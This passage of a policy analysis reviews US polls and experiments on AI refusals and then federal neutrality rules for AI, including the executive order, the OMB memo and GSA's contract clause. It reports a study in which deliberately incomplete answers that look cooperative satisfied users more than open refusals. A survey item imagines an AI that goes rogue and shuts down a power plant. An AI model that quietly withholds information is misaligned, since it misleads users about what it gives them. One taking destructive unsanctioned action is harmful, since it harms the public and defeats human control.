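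Pew also asked whether companies should restrict extremely violent content. Support fell from 71% in 2023 to 58% in 2025, a drop of 13 points, compared with five for false information. It fell among both Republicans and Democrats. The argument about the lab leak has no obvious bearing on violent videos, so the recent decline in support for limits probably has a broader cause than anger about COVID-19.

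### Why support follows the White House

Democrats' support for government restrictions was highest in the two surveys taken under Biden and lowest in the two taken under Trump. The most likely explanation is that people hear "the U.S. government" and think of whoever is running it. A Democrat who trusted Biden's health officials to identify a false claim about vaccines may not want Trump's officials to have the same power, even if their views on false information have not changed.

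This explanation fits the questions about companies less well, since Democrats' support for company restrictions also fell after 2023. They may also have lost trust in the companies as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg moved closer to Trump, but Pew did not ask for reasons.

Opinions about AI regulation changed in the same way after Trump returned. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the shares of each party, including independents who lean towards it, with little or no confidence in the government and in companies:

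| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

In 2024 Republicans were more doubtful than Democrats about government regulation, as the COVID-19 comparison would predict. By February 2026 Democrats were more doubtful, by 13 points. If memories of pandemic censorship had been the main reason for Republicans' doubts, those doubts should not have fallen so quickly under a new president. Republicans could reply that the danger had passed because Trump had ordered officials to stop pressuring companies, but their objection would then be to a particular administration rather than to regulation itself.

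Low confidence also doesn't imply opposition to rules. Respondents may choose "not too much" because they expect the government to censor chatbots or because they expect it to let the companies do as they please. The second worry may well be common, since *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the same survey, found that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

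Republicans have also become friendlier to AI companies. The Harris Poll, a market research firm, ranks the reputations of the 100 most visible companies in the United States. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year.

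This result fits poorly with the view that Republican voters see AI companies as successors to the platforms that censored them. John Gerzema, the Harris Poll's chief executive, said that his surveys had placed big technology companies on the left for a decade, and that most AI companies had now shifted to the right. Republicans may have come to view the companies more favorably because the companies loosened their limits or because Trump embraced the industry, but reputation scores don't measure the reason.

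Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of one point between the parties. Earlier in 2026 it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Yet it ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. The public dispute had evidently not ruined its reputation with Republican voters, though many of them may not have heard about it.

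### What people look for in an AI service

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports the most detailed academic survey on limits to AI outputs, conducted in March 2024 with 1,756 people in the United States and 1,800 in Germany. The American interviews began on 1 March, eight days after Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, so the argument about "woke" AI was still recent.

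Participants rated how important four features were to them when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). The average scores were:

| Feature | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable information | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures to prevent illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias and treat groups fairly | 5.54 | 4.75 |
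| An aspirational picture of society that encourages positive values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Americans therefore valued safety measures highly, and more than Germans did. They rated the fourth feature lowest, though still above the midpoint of 4. That feature is the closest to what Google attempted with Gemini's historical pictures.

When Jungherr and Rauchfleisch combined responses from the two countries, supporters of the Democrats and the German Greens rated all four features higher than other people. The differences were small among Americans alone. After controlling for age, gender, education, use of AI and ideology, Democrats gave clearly higher ratings only to the aspirational picture of society, by about a quarter of a point.

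Ideology made the most difference to ratings of bias reduction. Americans' ratings fell by 0.11 points with each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point ideology scale, so the most conservative people rated bias reduction about two-thirds of a point lower than the most liberal did. For safety, the estimated difference between the two extremes was about a quarter of a point and could easily have been due to chance. American women rated safety 0.69 points higher than men did, a larger difference than the one between the ideological extremes.

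The same survey tested whether people who care more about free speech object more to limits on AI. It asked participants how far they agreed that everybody should be free to say publicly what they believe to be true, and that people should be able to express any idea, however controversial. In the two countries combined, people who agreed more strongly rated AI safety measures slightly more important than others did, whereas earlier research on social media had often found that people with such views resisted moderation. The higher safety ratings came entirely from Germany. Americans who cared more about free speech wanted accuracy somewhat more, but their ratings of safety, bias reduction and the aspirational picture did not measurably differ from those of other Americans.

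Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not regard AI output as speech in the way they regard a person's post. They warn against automatically applying assumptions from platform debates to AI, as the COVID-19 comparison more or less does.

However, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked about choosing a product. A defender of free speech could prefer a cautious chatbot for his own use and still object if every company, or the government, imposed the same caution on everyone. The question also mentioned no trade-off. Pew's respondents could choose fewer falsehoods only by accepting some loss of free information, while Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's could ask for safety without giving anything up. Few people would say it is unimportant to prevent "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content", and the phrase doesn't specify who decides what is harmful.

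### Stricter about AI than about social media

A survey of 33 countries comes closest to a direct comparison because it asked about both social media and generative AI. YouGov and its partners conducted it in October 2024 for The Future of Free Speech (2025), the think tank that also audited chatbots' refusals. Respondents strongly supported restrictions on generative AI by governments and technology companies. They were more permissive about social media, where larger shares wanted no regulation or wanted to leave it to the companies.

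Jacob Mchangama, who runs the think tank, gave more detail in the FIRE essay *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*. In every country except Taiwan, the most popular option was for both governments and companies to regulate AI. Fewer than half of the people in every country supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Support for AI-made fake videos or images of politicians never exceeded 38%.

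Americans judge the same message differently depending on whether a person or AI produces it. In an article by Angele Latham, Mchangama said that most would allow people to insult the flag, but that far fewer would allow AI-generated content that does so. Those who compare AI refusals to COVID-19 content moderation want Americans to do nearly the opposite and extend their dislike of limits on posts to AI.

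Mchangama did not welcome these results. He argues that blocking speech before anyone has produced it could turn AI into a tool of censorship, and he wants people to punish fraud and harassment instead of restricting AI. An advocacy group has little reason to exaggerate findings that hurt its case, so these findings are more credible than those of a poll that confirms its sponsor's position.

The United States also had one of the three largest drops in overall support for free speech between the think tank's 2021 and 2024 surveys, along with Japan and Israel. That drop can be consistent with a backlash against pandemic censorship, because the index mostly concerns subjects such as religion, minorities, homosexuality and the flag. Someone could become less tolerant of flag-burning while becoming angrier about Facebook's treatment of the lab leak.

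These questions also provide little evidence about how people view ordinary refusals, because they concern insults and faked videos, which a user makes with AI and may then spread. A person who wants a model to refuse such requests may still expect it to explain the evidence for a laboratory origin of COVID-19 when asked.

### The free-speech polls

FIRE, Greg Lukianoff's organisation, has sponsored two polls whose headlines suggest that the public is much more worried about regulation. Morning Consult conducted the first in May 2025, surveying 2,005 registered voters. FIRE's *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025) reports that 47% put protecting free speech in politics first, even if some deceptive content gets through, while 37% put stopping deceptive content first. It also reports that 81% were concerned that officials might abuse rules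 on election-related AI content to suppress criticism of themselves.

The headline's "strongly" overstates a figure below half. In the same poll, 60% thought sharing AI-generated content did more harm to elections than government regulation of it would. Two-thirds said it would be unacceptable to use AI to make a realistic political ad showing a candidate at an event he never attended. Respondents evidently disliked both the fakes and the prospect of politicians regulating them.

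Mchangama's essay gives less lopsided figures for a FIRE poll from the same month. It reports that 47% put free speech first, while 41% thought it more important to protect people from misinformation. It also puts concern about abuse at 69%, a figure that may differ because it counts only people who were at least "moderately" concerned. Across the two sets of figures, free speech led by six to ten points.

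Only ten weeks earlier, 51% of Pew's respondents had said that the government should restrict false information even at some cost to freedom. The public is unlikely to have changed its mind that fast. FIRE polled registered voters, not all adults, and asked about "free speech in politics", which sounds more valuable than Pew's "freedom of information". FIRE also asked about political messages, where officials have an obvious interest in silencing critics, while Pew asked about false information of every kind, including fake cures.

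In January 2026, FIRE added questions on AI to its quarterly National Speech Index. The Polarization Research Lab at Dartmouth College surveyed 1,000 Americans for it. According to FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), 72% were at least somewhat concerned about the everyday use of AI, and the same share were at least somewhat concerned about the government regulating "human-made expression that uses AI".

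The second phrase assumes that what a person produces with AI is that person's own expression, which is a contested legal claim. In the May 2025 poll, voters were evenly split over whether AI was fundamentally different from other forms of speech. Fewer people could well have said they were worried if the question had been about the government regulating "content that AI systems generate."

The most striking result in the January poll was that 92% of respondents said it was at least somewhat important for governments to protect free speech when regulating AI. This result is of little use to legislators because the question did not make respondents choose between free speech and limits on AI answers. Someone who wants chatbots to refuse all questions about vaccines could still say that free speech matters.

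Both polls show that Americans worry about politicians using AI rules to protect themselves. In January 2026, 72% were concerned about this, including 41% who were very or extremely concerned. Republicans accused the Biden administration of something similar over Facebook. The same concern would apply equally to a Republican attorney general who threatened OpenAI because ChatGPT had ranked Trump badly. But FIRE asked about laws, not about companies deciding on their own what their models will refuse.

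### Fines for dangerous answers

Voters favor much stricter rules when a question describes a specific harm. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, combining a national sample with larger samples in Michigan and five Republican states. About 80% nationally wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children.

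The survey also described five failures and asked whether the company responsible should face major fines or penalties. The shares of voters who said yes were:

| Failure | Share in favour of major penalties |
|---|---|
| The AI convinces a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| The AI gives instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| The AI goes rogue and shuts down a power plant | 69% |
| The AI causes a major error in a legal case | 58% |
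| The AI gives a student incorrect study help | 43% |

A company that faces a large fine for helping a terrorist has to make its model refuse such requests, so these voters were asking for refusals, though the survey did not use that word. Support in the Republican states was mostly at or above the national level. Support for penalizing bad homework help is perhaps more surprising, since it implies that over two-fifths of voters would punish a company for plain factual mistakes.

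Toscano and Stone also showed people statements by public figures without naming the speakers. The statement that did worst was by Marc Andreessen, one of the first to call AI safety a form of censorship. Among respondents, 32% agreed and 31% disagreed with his view that AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever created and that spreading it is a moral obligation, while 44% agreed with Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against working people and installs a rich and powerful elite. Neither statement was about censorship, so the result does not measure support for Andreessen's argument about it, but it does show that Republican politicians could make a more popular complaint about AI.

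The survey included an experiment on preemption, which here means a federal law overriding state laws on AI. Each respondent considered one hypothetical candidate for Congress with a randomly chosen party and position on AI. Differences in the answers should therefore reflect the candidate's position rather than differences between respondents.

In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican candidates who backed preemption lost support among both Republican and Democratic voters. Republican candidates in other states did not lose support for doing so. Making companies liable for harm to children was popular in all groups of states. Toscano and Stone advise skepticism about what people say about switching their vote, since partisans rarely desert their party over one issue.

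The institute had publicly opposed preemption before it ran the survey, so it has an interest in these findings, just as FIRE has in its own. Its liability questions also favor the answer it wanted. The scenario in which an AI has already "convinced" a teenager to commit suicide assumes that the AI is to blame, and the list omits the possibility that a company afraid of fines may also refuse harmless requests.

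### How people react when a chatbot says no

People who favour limits in a poll may still resent running into them. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 Americans judge 3,840 answers to requests that could be innocent or harmful, such as one for classic jokes. They told each participant to imagine a motive, such as compiling a humour book or finding jokes to offend a particular group. The answers included full compliance, flat refusal, refusal with an explanation, an offer of a safer topic, and only vague general information.

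Participants liked full compliance best, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions, and flat refusals least. Vague answers, which Zheng and colleagues define as seemingly cooperative but deliberately incomplete, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. These answers are a fairly close equivalent of demotion on Facebook. The result is uncomfortable for anyone worried about hidden censorship, because people were happier when they could not easily tell that the model was withholding something.

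In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a series of 18 exchanges with an AI system. Some people saw only answers, true or false, while others also saw a few or many refusals. Participants were most satisfied with true answers, followed by false answers, and least satisfied with refusals, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate.

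Explaining refusals made them more acceptable when they were rare but not when they were frequent. Participants also placed no extra trust in the answers of a system that sometimes refused, so they seem not to have taken its refusals as a sign of care.

So the public would fine a company for bad study help but dislikes the caution that might prevent it. People can hold both views because as voters they think about what chatbots might tell others, while as users they want an answer now. A company therefore can't learn from satisfaction scores alone what the public wants its models to refuse.

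Neither experiment shows whether people see refusals as censorship, since annoyed participants may simply have wanted the answer. Nahar and colleagues deliberately left out politics and religion, and their refusals either gave no reason or cited a lack of reliable information. Zheng and colleagues included requests involving false information but did not balance their sample by age, sex or party.

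Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, entirely about politics, in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They asked 7,434 Americans for their own positions on divisive issues such as abortion and gun control, then had each person rate four AI answers without knowing which model had written them. The study covered 20 issues and collected 208,152 ratings.

Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer by how much each side of an issue approves of it. They measure the two sides' approval of each answer, s₁ and s₂, on a scale from 0 to 1. They discard any answer if another has higher approval on one side and at least equal approval on the other. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest approval gap, |s₁ − s₂|.

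Suppose that one answer scores 0.85 with supporters of gun control and 0.40 with opponents, a second scores 0.72 and 0.70, and a third scores 0.50 with both. The third is eliminated because the second scores higher with both sides, even though the third's scores are equal. The second then wins because the gap between its two scores is 0.02, compared with 0.45 for the first. A refusal could fail in the same way as the third answer, by treating both sides equally but satisfying neither.

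On every issue, at least one answer won high approval from both sides. The type of answer that did so most often gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. Approval of these balanced answers differed between the two sides by less than five points on average. It was also less than ten points below approval of answers that argued only for the participant's own side.

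The models' ordinary answers did less well. Answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama pleased the liberal side more on average, and only Grok's did not. This means the conservative complaint about slant has support from ordinary readers as well as from classifications by researchers and other models. It also suggests that many conservatives would accept a model with limits if it stated their case fairly.

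Stray and colleagues chose questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and avoided factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. Their results therefore don't extend to factual questions about COVID-19, such as whether the virus came from a laboratory or whether vaccines cause a particular side effect. Giving each side a paragraph is sensible when someone asks about abortion, but it would mislead someone who asked whether bleach cures COVID-19.

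Accusations of bias can also change how people receive an AI model's answer. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers warned Republicans that chatbots had learned from left-leaning material and warned Democrats that they had learned from right-leaning material. Believing that a chatbot was biased made it less persuasive. Politicians who call AI models censored may therefore reduce people's trust in the models, whether or not the charge is accurate. However, the warnings were about slanted training data and did not mention refusals or the pandemic.

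### The missing question

Even the largest regular survey on AI has no questions about refusals. The questions published in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) cover how people use chatbots, how confident they feel with them and what effect they expect AI to have. Pew offered people who don't use chatbots five possible reasons, including privacy, inaccurate information and lack of interest, but neither political bias nor refusals was on the list. At the time, 51% of adults said they did not use chatbots, so many Americans' opinions about refusals must be based on what they have heard.

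A useful survey would describe a specific refusal and ask whether it was acceptable. One group might read about a chatbot that declined to write an essay arguing that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory, a second about one that declined to praise a politician, and a third about one that declined to explain how to make a virus more infectious. Half of each group, chosen at random, would first read a short, accurate account of how Facebook banned claims that COVID-19 was man-made and then reversed the ban.

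If the pandemic affects people's views only where the cases are alike, the reminder should make them less tolerant of the refusal to write the essay and not change their view of the refusal to give virus instructions. If people accept the broader argument of the House Republicans' report on AI, they should become less tolerant of both refusals. Researchers could also tell some respondents that the company refused after a call from the White House, and vary the president's party. This would separate objections to a company's own policy from objections to government pressure on the company (jawboning), which existing polls mostly combine.

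Such a survey would need roughly 1,570 people in each group to reliably detect a five-point difference between two groups. Pew's survey of February 2026 had 5,119 participants, of whom about 46% were Republicans or leaned Republican. Splitting them into two groups would leave fewer than 1,200 people in each, too few to reliably detect that difference for even one type of refusal.

The experiment would also show only what a reminder does today, not whether the pandemic had already shaped people's views. To find that out, pollsters could ask people who object to a refusal to explain why in their own words, before mentioning COVID-19, and count how many bring it up. Pew could go further, because it surveys the same panel repeatedly and may be able to match people's earlier answers about online restrictions with new ones about chatbots. It would still need to account for party and for distrust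 of technology companies that began before 2020. A Republican who disliked Facebook in 2018 might have resented both the pandemic rules and AI refusals without the first resentment causing the second.

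## Federal demands for politically neutral AI

On 23 July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Until then, Republicans had mostly complained that officials had too much influence over what technology companies let people say. But the order required officials to decide whether a model's answers were neutral enough for the government to buy it.

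### Vance's speeches and the AI Action Plan

Vice President JD Vance outlined the policy at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said that AI must stay free from ideological bias and that the administration would not let American AI become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". He also criticised European rules on online content, saying that protecting a child from a predator is different from keeping an adult from an opinion that the government considers misinformation. That distinction leaves room for many AI refusals, such as declining to help a predator, because they do not withhold an opinion from anyone.

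Vance discussed AI and COVID-19 content moderation in separate speeches three days apart. In the first, his example of AI gone wrong was Gemini's depiction of George Washington as black. In the second, in Munich, he accused the Biden administration of bullying social media companies into censoring supposed misinformation, such as the lab-leak theory.

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, a few hours before Trump signed the order. The plan directs NIST, the federal standards agency, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary, so the deletions don't free companies from any legal duty, but they withdraw official encouragement to treat false statements as a risk. That encouragement was one of House Republicans' main complaints about the Biden administration.

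The plan also directs NIST's testing centre to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The administration thus accepted the complaint about misinformation but not the House Republicans' suspicion of pre-deployment testing. The plan still calls for scrutiny of political opinions, as the same centre is to examine Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points.

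### The order's two principles

In his order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump mainly targets DEI, which he defines to include the "suppression or distortion" of facts about race or sex. He does not mention the pandemic, social media or censorship. He gives three examples of AI models that went wrong. One changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third told a user not to misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Only the second example involves a refusal, and Trump objects to it as unequal treatment.

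Trump calls his two requirements the Unbiased AI Principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily find out about them.

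That last exception could be broad, because Trump told the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to let vendors meet the openness requirement by disclosing a model's hidden instructions, specifications or test results. A developer may therefore be able to defend a controversial policy by publishing it, although the model must still be a "neutral" tool.

The order binds agencies only when they buy large language models, even though two of Trump's three examples concern images. OMB later told agencies to apply its guidance to image generators "where practicable".

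Trump presents these demands as a purchasing decision. He writes that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market but has an obligation not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), the government is the technology industry's biggest buyer, so companies must now weigh their content decisions against the administration's "whims".

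### What vendors must disclose

OMB issued its instructions to agencies on 11 December 2025, three weeks after Trump's deadline. In the memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025), budget director Russell Vought repeated the two principles but left out "such as DEI", so the version that agencies apply does not name any forbidden belief.

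Agencies must request four things from every vendor of a language model:

- the developer's acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the model and what risks it found
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance may also ask which types of output the vendor's safety filters restrict, what hidden instructions the model receives, and whether anyone has modified the model to comply with foreign rules. It may request the results of bias tests, including those that use matched political prompts, as Anthropic's public test does. OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where possible.

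All new contracts for language models must include terms on the principles. Agencies should make these terms material to payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. If an agency ends a contract for this reason after giving the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem, Trump's order requires the vendor to pay for removing its model.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and set up a process for their staff to report offending answers. They must change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before using an option to extend them. The memo does not bind national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it there. It also does not cover models that an agency obtains free under an open-source licence, or AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration.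 The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

### How an agency would judge a refusal

Neither principle mentions refusals, so an agency would have to work out from their wording whether a particular refusal was a violation.

If a federal employee asked a model whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory and it declined because experts had debunked the theory, the refusal would probably violate the first principle. The evidence is contradictory, and the model should have acknowledged that. This is where the order comes closest to the comparison with COVID-19 content moderation, although Trump did not make that comparison. The agency would have a weaker case if the employee had asked for an essay arguing for a laboratory origin, because the principle covers requests for "factual information or analysis" and such an essay is advocacy.

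A model that praises Democrats but refuses to praise Republicans appears to clearly violate the second principle, while one that declines to praise any politician would be unhelpful but neutral. In less clear cases, an agency would have to decide whether the developer meant to favour one side. It is unclear whether an unintended slant from the training text counts as a violation, because the principle bans only the intentional encoding of ideological judgements, but its demand for a neutral tool is not limited to intentional bias.

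Refusing to explain how to make a virus more infectious would violate neither principle. It favours no party, and OMB does not require vendors to remove safety filters. Vendors have to describe their filters only if the agency asks for more than the minimum information, so an agency that doesn't ask could buy a model without learning much about what it blocks.

A vendor would not lose its contract over a single bad refusal in any of these cases, because it would first get a chance to correct the refusal.

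### GSA's attempt to ban refusals

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, went much further in March 2026. Its draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), stated that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". The clause would also let the government use the system for any lawful purpose, whatever the vendor's own terms.

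GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. A model could therefore keep the refusals it had learned in training, but a vendor would apparently have to switch off filters or hidden instructions that enforced its own policies. The law firm Baker Botts told its clients that the clause would override vendors' safety policies. But GSA also wanted notice within seven days of any change that weakened a model's safety guardrails, so it seems to have valued guardrails as long as the government, not the vendor, decided when they applied.

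GSA's draft AI clause was the most direct federal attack on AI refusals, but it probably had little to do with the pandemic. The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* places the draft after the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic" over the company's safeguards on surveillance and weapons. The draft's licence for "any lawful Government purpose" would have settled that dispute in the government's favour. However, only the timing and wording link the draft to the dispute, and GSA had circulated an earlier draft in January.

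GSA published a revised version on 17 June, and lawyers disagreed about whether it kept the ban. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, told contractors that the ban was gone. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, listed it among the largely unchanged provisions. A vendor would have had trouble relying on either account to decide whether its filters were allowed.

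The June draft was stricter about neutrality. In March GSA had asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the two principles, but the June draft required them to ensure that the model followed them. According to Venable (2026), another law firm, the draft also barred contractors from introducing ideological judgements through their choice of training data, system prompts or other settings. This ban could apply to a company that resells a model and only writes instructions for it.

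GSA received more than 75 comments. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir asked the agency to withdraw the whole rule and objected to being responsible for models it did not control. A coalition of contractors said many of its members could not "guarantee model neutrality". Their concern was reasonable, since a reseller cannot see most of the decisions that give a model its political slant, let alone reverse them.

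GSA dropped most of the neutrality language in its final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, quotes the new duty to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that puts accuracy and objectivity first, and describes no ban on refusals. The three versions compare as follows:

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
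|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Contractor must ensure it | No general duty, but "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| Government tests for "unsolicited ideological content" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suspension of a model | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage set in each contract | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

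Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah". In *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), she told Will that the change showed how "unworkable" the neutrality requirement was, both technically and contractually. GSA cannot drop the requirement altogether while Trump's order stands. The clause no longer lists the principles, but vendors must still hand over documents about them on request.

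Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried about the tests for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought the final clause was much less open to political abuse but said it still left "a little bit of room" for an official to coerce a vendor. A vendor that doesn't know how officials will define ideology might act before any official tries to coerce it, much as Facebook seems to have banned the lab-leak claim without being asked.

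The clause is temporary policy until GSA completes a formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to the standing contracts that agencies use for many of their purchases.

### Missouri's letters about Trump's ranking

Missouri attorney general Andrew Bailey threatened OpenAI in July 2025 over ChatGPT's ranking of Trump, and he also wrote to Google, Microsoft and Meta. He complained that the companies' chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism".

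Bailey's legal theory was consumer fraud. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* recounts his argument that the companies advertised their chatbots as sources of undistorted fact and then gave customers "deeply misleading answers". A state can punish a company for lying about its product, but a customer who asks for a ranking of presidents can hardly expect a result that nobody disputes.

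Bailey also demanded all documents about "prohibiting, delisting, down-ranking, suppressing" or otherwise obscuring any input to produce a "deliberately curated response". He was applying content moderation terms, such as those for how platforms and search engines treat other people's material, to a system that writes its own answers. Because developers select and filter training data at every stage, his request could have covered almost everything they had written about building a model. He called the rankings "censorship targeted at our President", although the chatbots had not suppressed anything Trump had said.

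In the pandemic case, Bailey's office had accused federal officials of veiled threats. Bailey threatened the companies openly, telling them that their chatbots' answers might have broken Missouri law. None of the Biden White House's published emails links a legal penalty to a particular opinion so plainly.

Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that an attorney general is not allowed to threaten a consumer protection case to change how a chatbot ranks the president. Evelyn Douek of Stanford thought the demand might work anyway. The documents could embarrass the companies even if Bailey never won in court, and she said the formal rule "doesn't matter" if companies have political reasons to appease officials. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment on the letters or did not respond to Platformer. The columnist disclosed that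 his partner works at Anthropic, which Bailey did not target.

### The government's own chatbot

Trump launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026 to help people find federal services and information. When a user asked that day whether the 2020 election had involved widespread fraud, the chatbot answered that official assessments had found none large enough to change the outcome. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, posted another answer, in which the chatbot said Joe Biden had won, and called it "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration".

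The next day the chatbot refused to answer the same question about fraud. "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections," it replied, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It still contradicted Trump on other subjects, including his claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

The White House said it would continue to update the site but did not say whether it had changed the settings. A new operator instruction or filter is the most likely explanation, since the refusal appeared overnight, concerned a narrow subject and was worded like a policy.

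The First Amendment does not stop the government from deciding what its own website will discuss, but the refusal is harder to reconcile with Trump's truth-seeking principle. Whether fraud changed the 2020 result is a factual question. Federal agencies have published findings on it, and the chatbot had reported them correctly a day earlier. If OpenAI's model had declined a question about the lab leak as "political commentary", Republicans would have had good reason to call that evasive. The same criticism applies here, and refusing on this subject makes it look as though someone was protecting the president.

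### Is this jawboning in reverse?

Critics of these measures argue that Republicans are now using government power to change what private companies let people read, which is what they accused Biden's officials of doing. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, made this argument when he wrote to the heads of leading AI companies in the week Trump signed the order. He called the order unconstitutional and urged them to resist it, arguing that it gave them a financial reason to avoid answers that would upset the administration.

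Supporters of the order can reply that the government, like any buyer, may specify what it buys, and that no company has to sell to it. An agency that uses a chatbot to summarise research or answer questions from the public needs it to be accurate, and has no duty to pay for one that lectures its staff. Trump also published his demands, so anyone can read them and challenge them in court, whereas the public learned about most of the White House's pandemic emails years later, through lawsuits and subpoenas.

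This reply works well for requirements that apply only to the product the government uses. The Supreme Court has long let the government choose the message of its own programmes, but in 2013 it struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could choose which work to fund, but could not use the money to control the groups' speech outside the programme. In 1996 the Court held that a Kansas county could not end a rubbish collector's contract in retaliation for his criticism of its officials. By the same logic, an agency may refuse a biased model for its own staff but may not punish OpenAI for ChatGPT's answers to other users.

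OMB's memo mostly stays within that limit, because a vendor can give agencies a version with separate instructions and settings. Requirements about training are more troublesome. Developers usually train one model for all their customers, so a change made for the government may also reach the public. The order covers how companies develop their models, and GSA's final clause includes the word "train", though it requires only reasonable efforts. Nobody has yet published evidence that the order caused a company to change its public chatbot, but that doesn't rule it out, since outsiders had little such evidence about Facebook in 2021 either.

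If a company's hope of winning federal business counts as pressure, as Markey argues, then so does Amazon's hope of earning goodwill at Biden's White House, which his fellow Democrats have generally resisted calling coercion.

The choice of targets is a more serious problem for the administration than the idea of neutral purchasing. Trump named DEI as a forbidden dogma but named no right-wing belief. If officials enforced the principles only against left-wing answers, they would practise the viewpoint discrimination that the Justice Department later accused Biden's officials of.

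Grok is the obvious test of whether the government will enforce the order. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, describes a complaint to OMB in which her organisation and others argued that Elon Musk's chatbot violated the order. They cited responses that claimed "white genocide" in South Africa and others that appeared to question the Holocaust's death toll. Grok was also by far the least even-handed of the five models the Center for AI Safety compared. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok writes that by March 2026 the administration had imposed none and was expanding its use of Grok.

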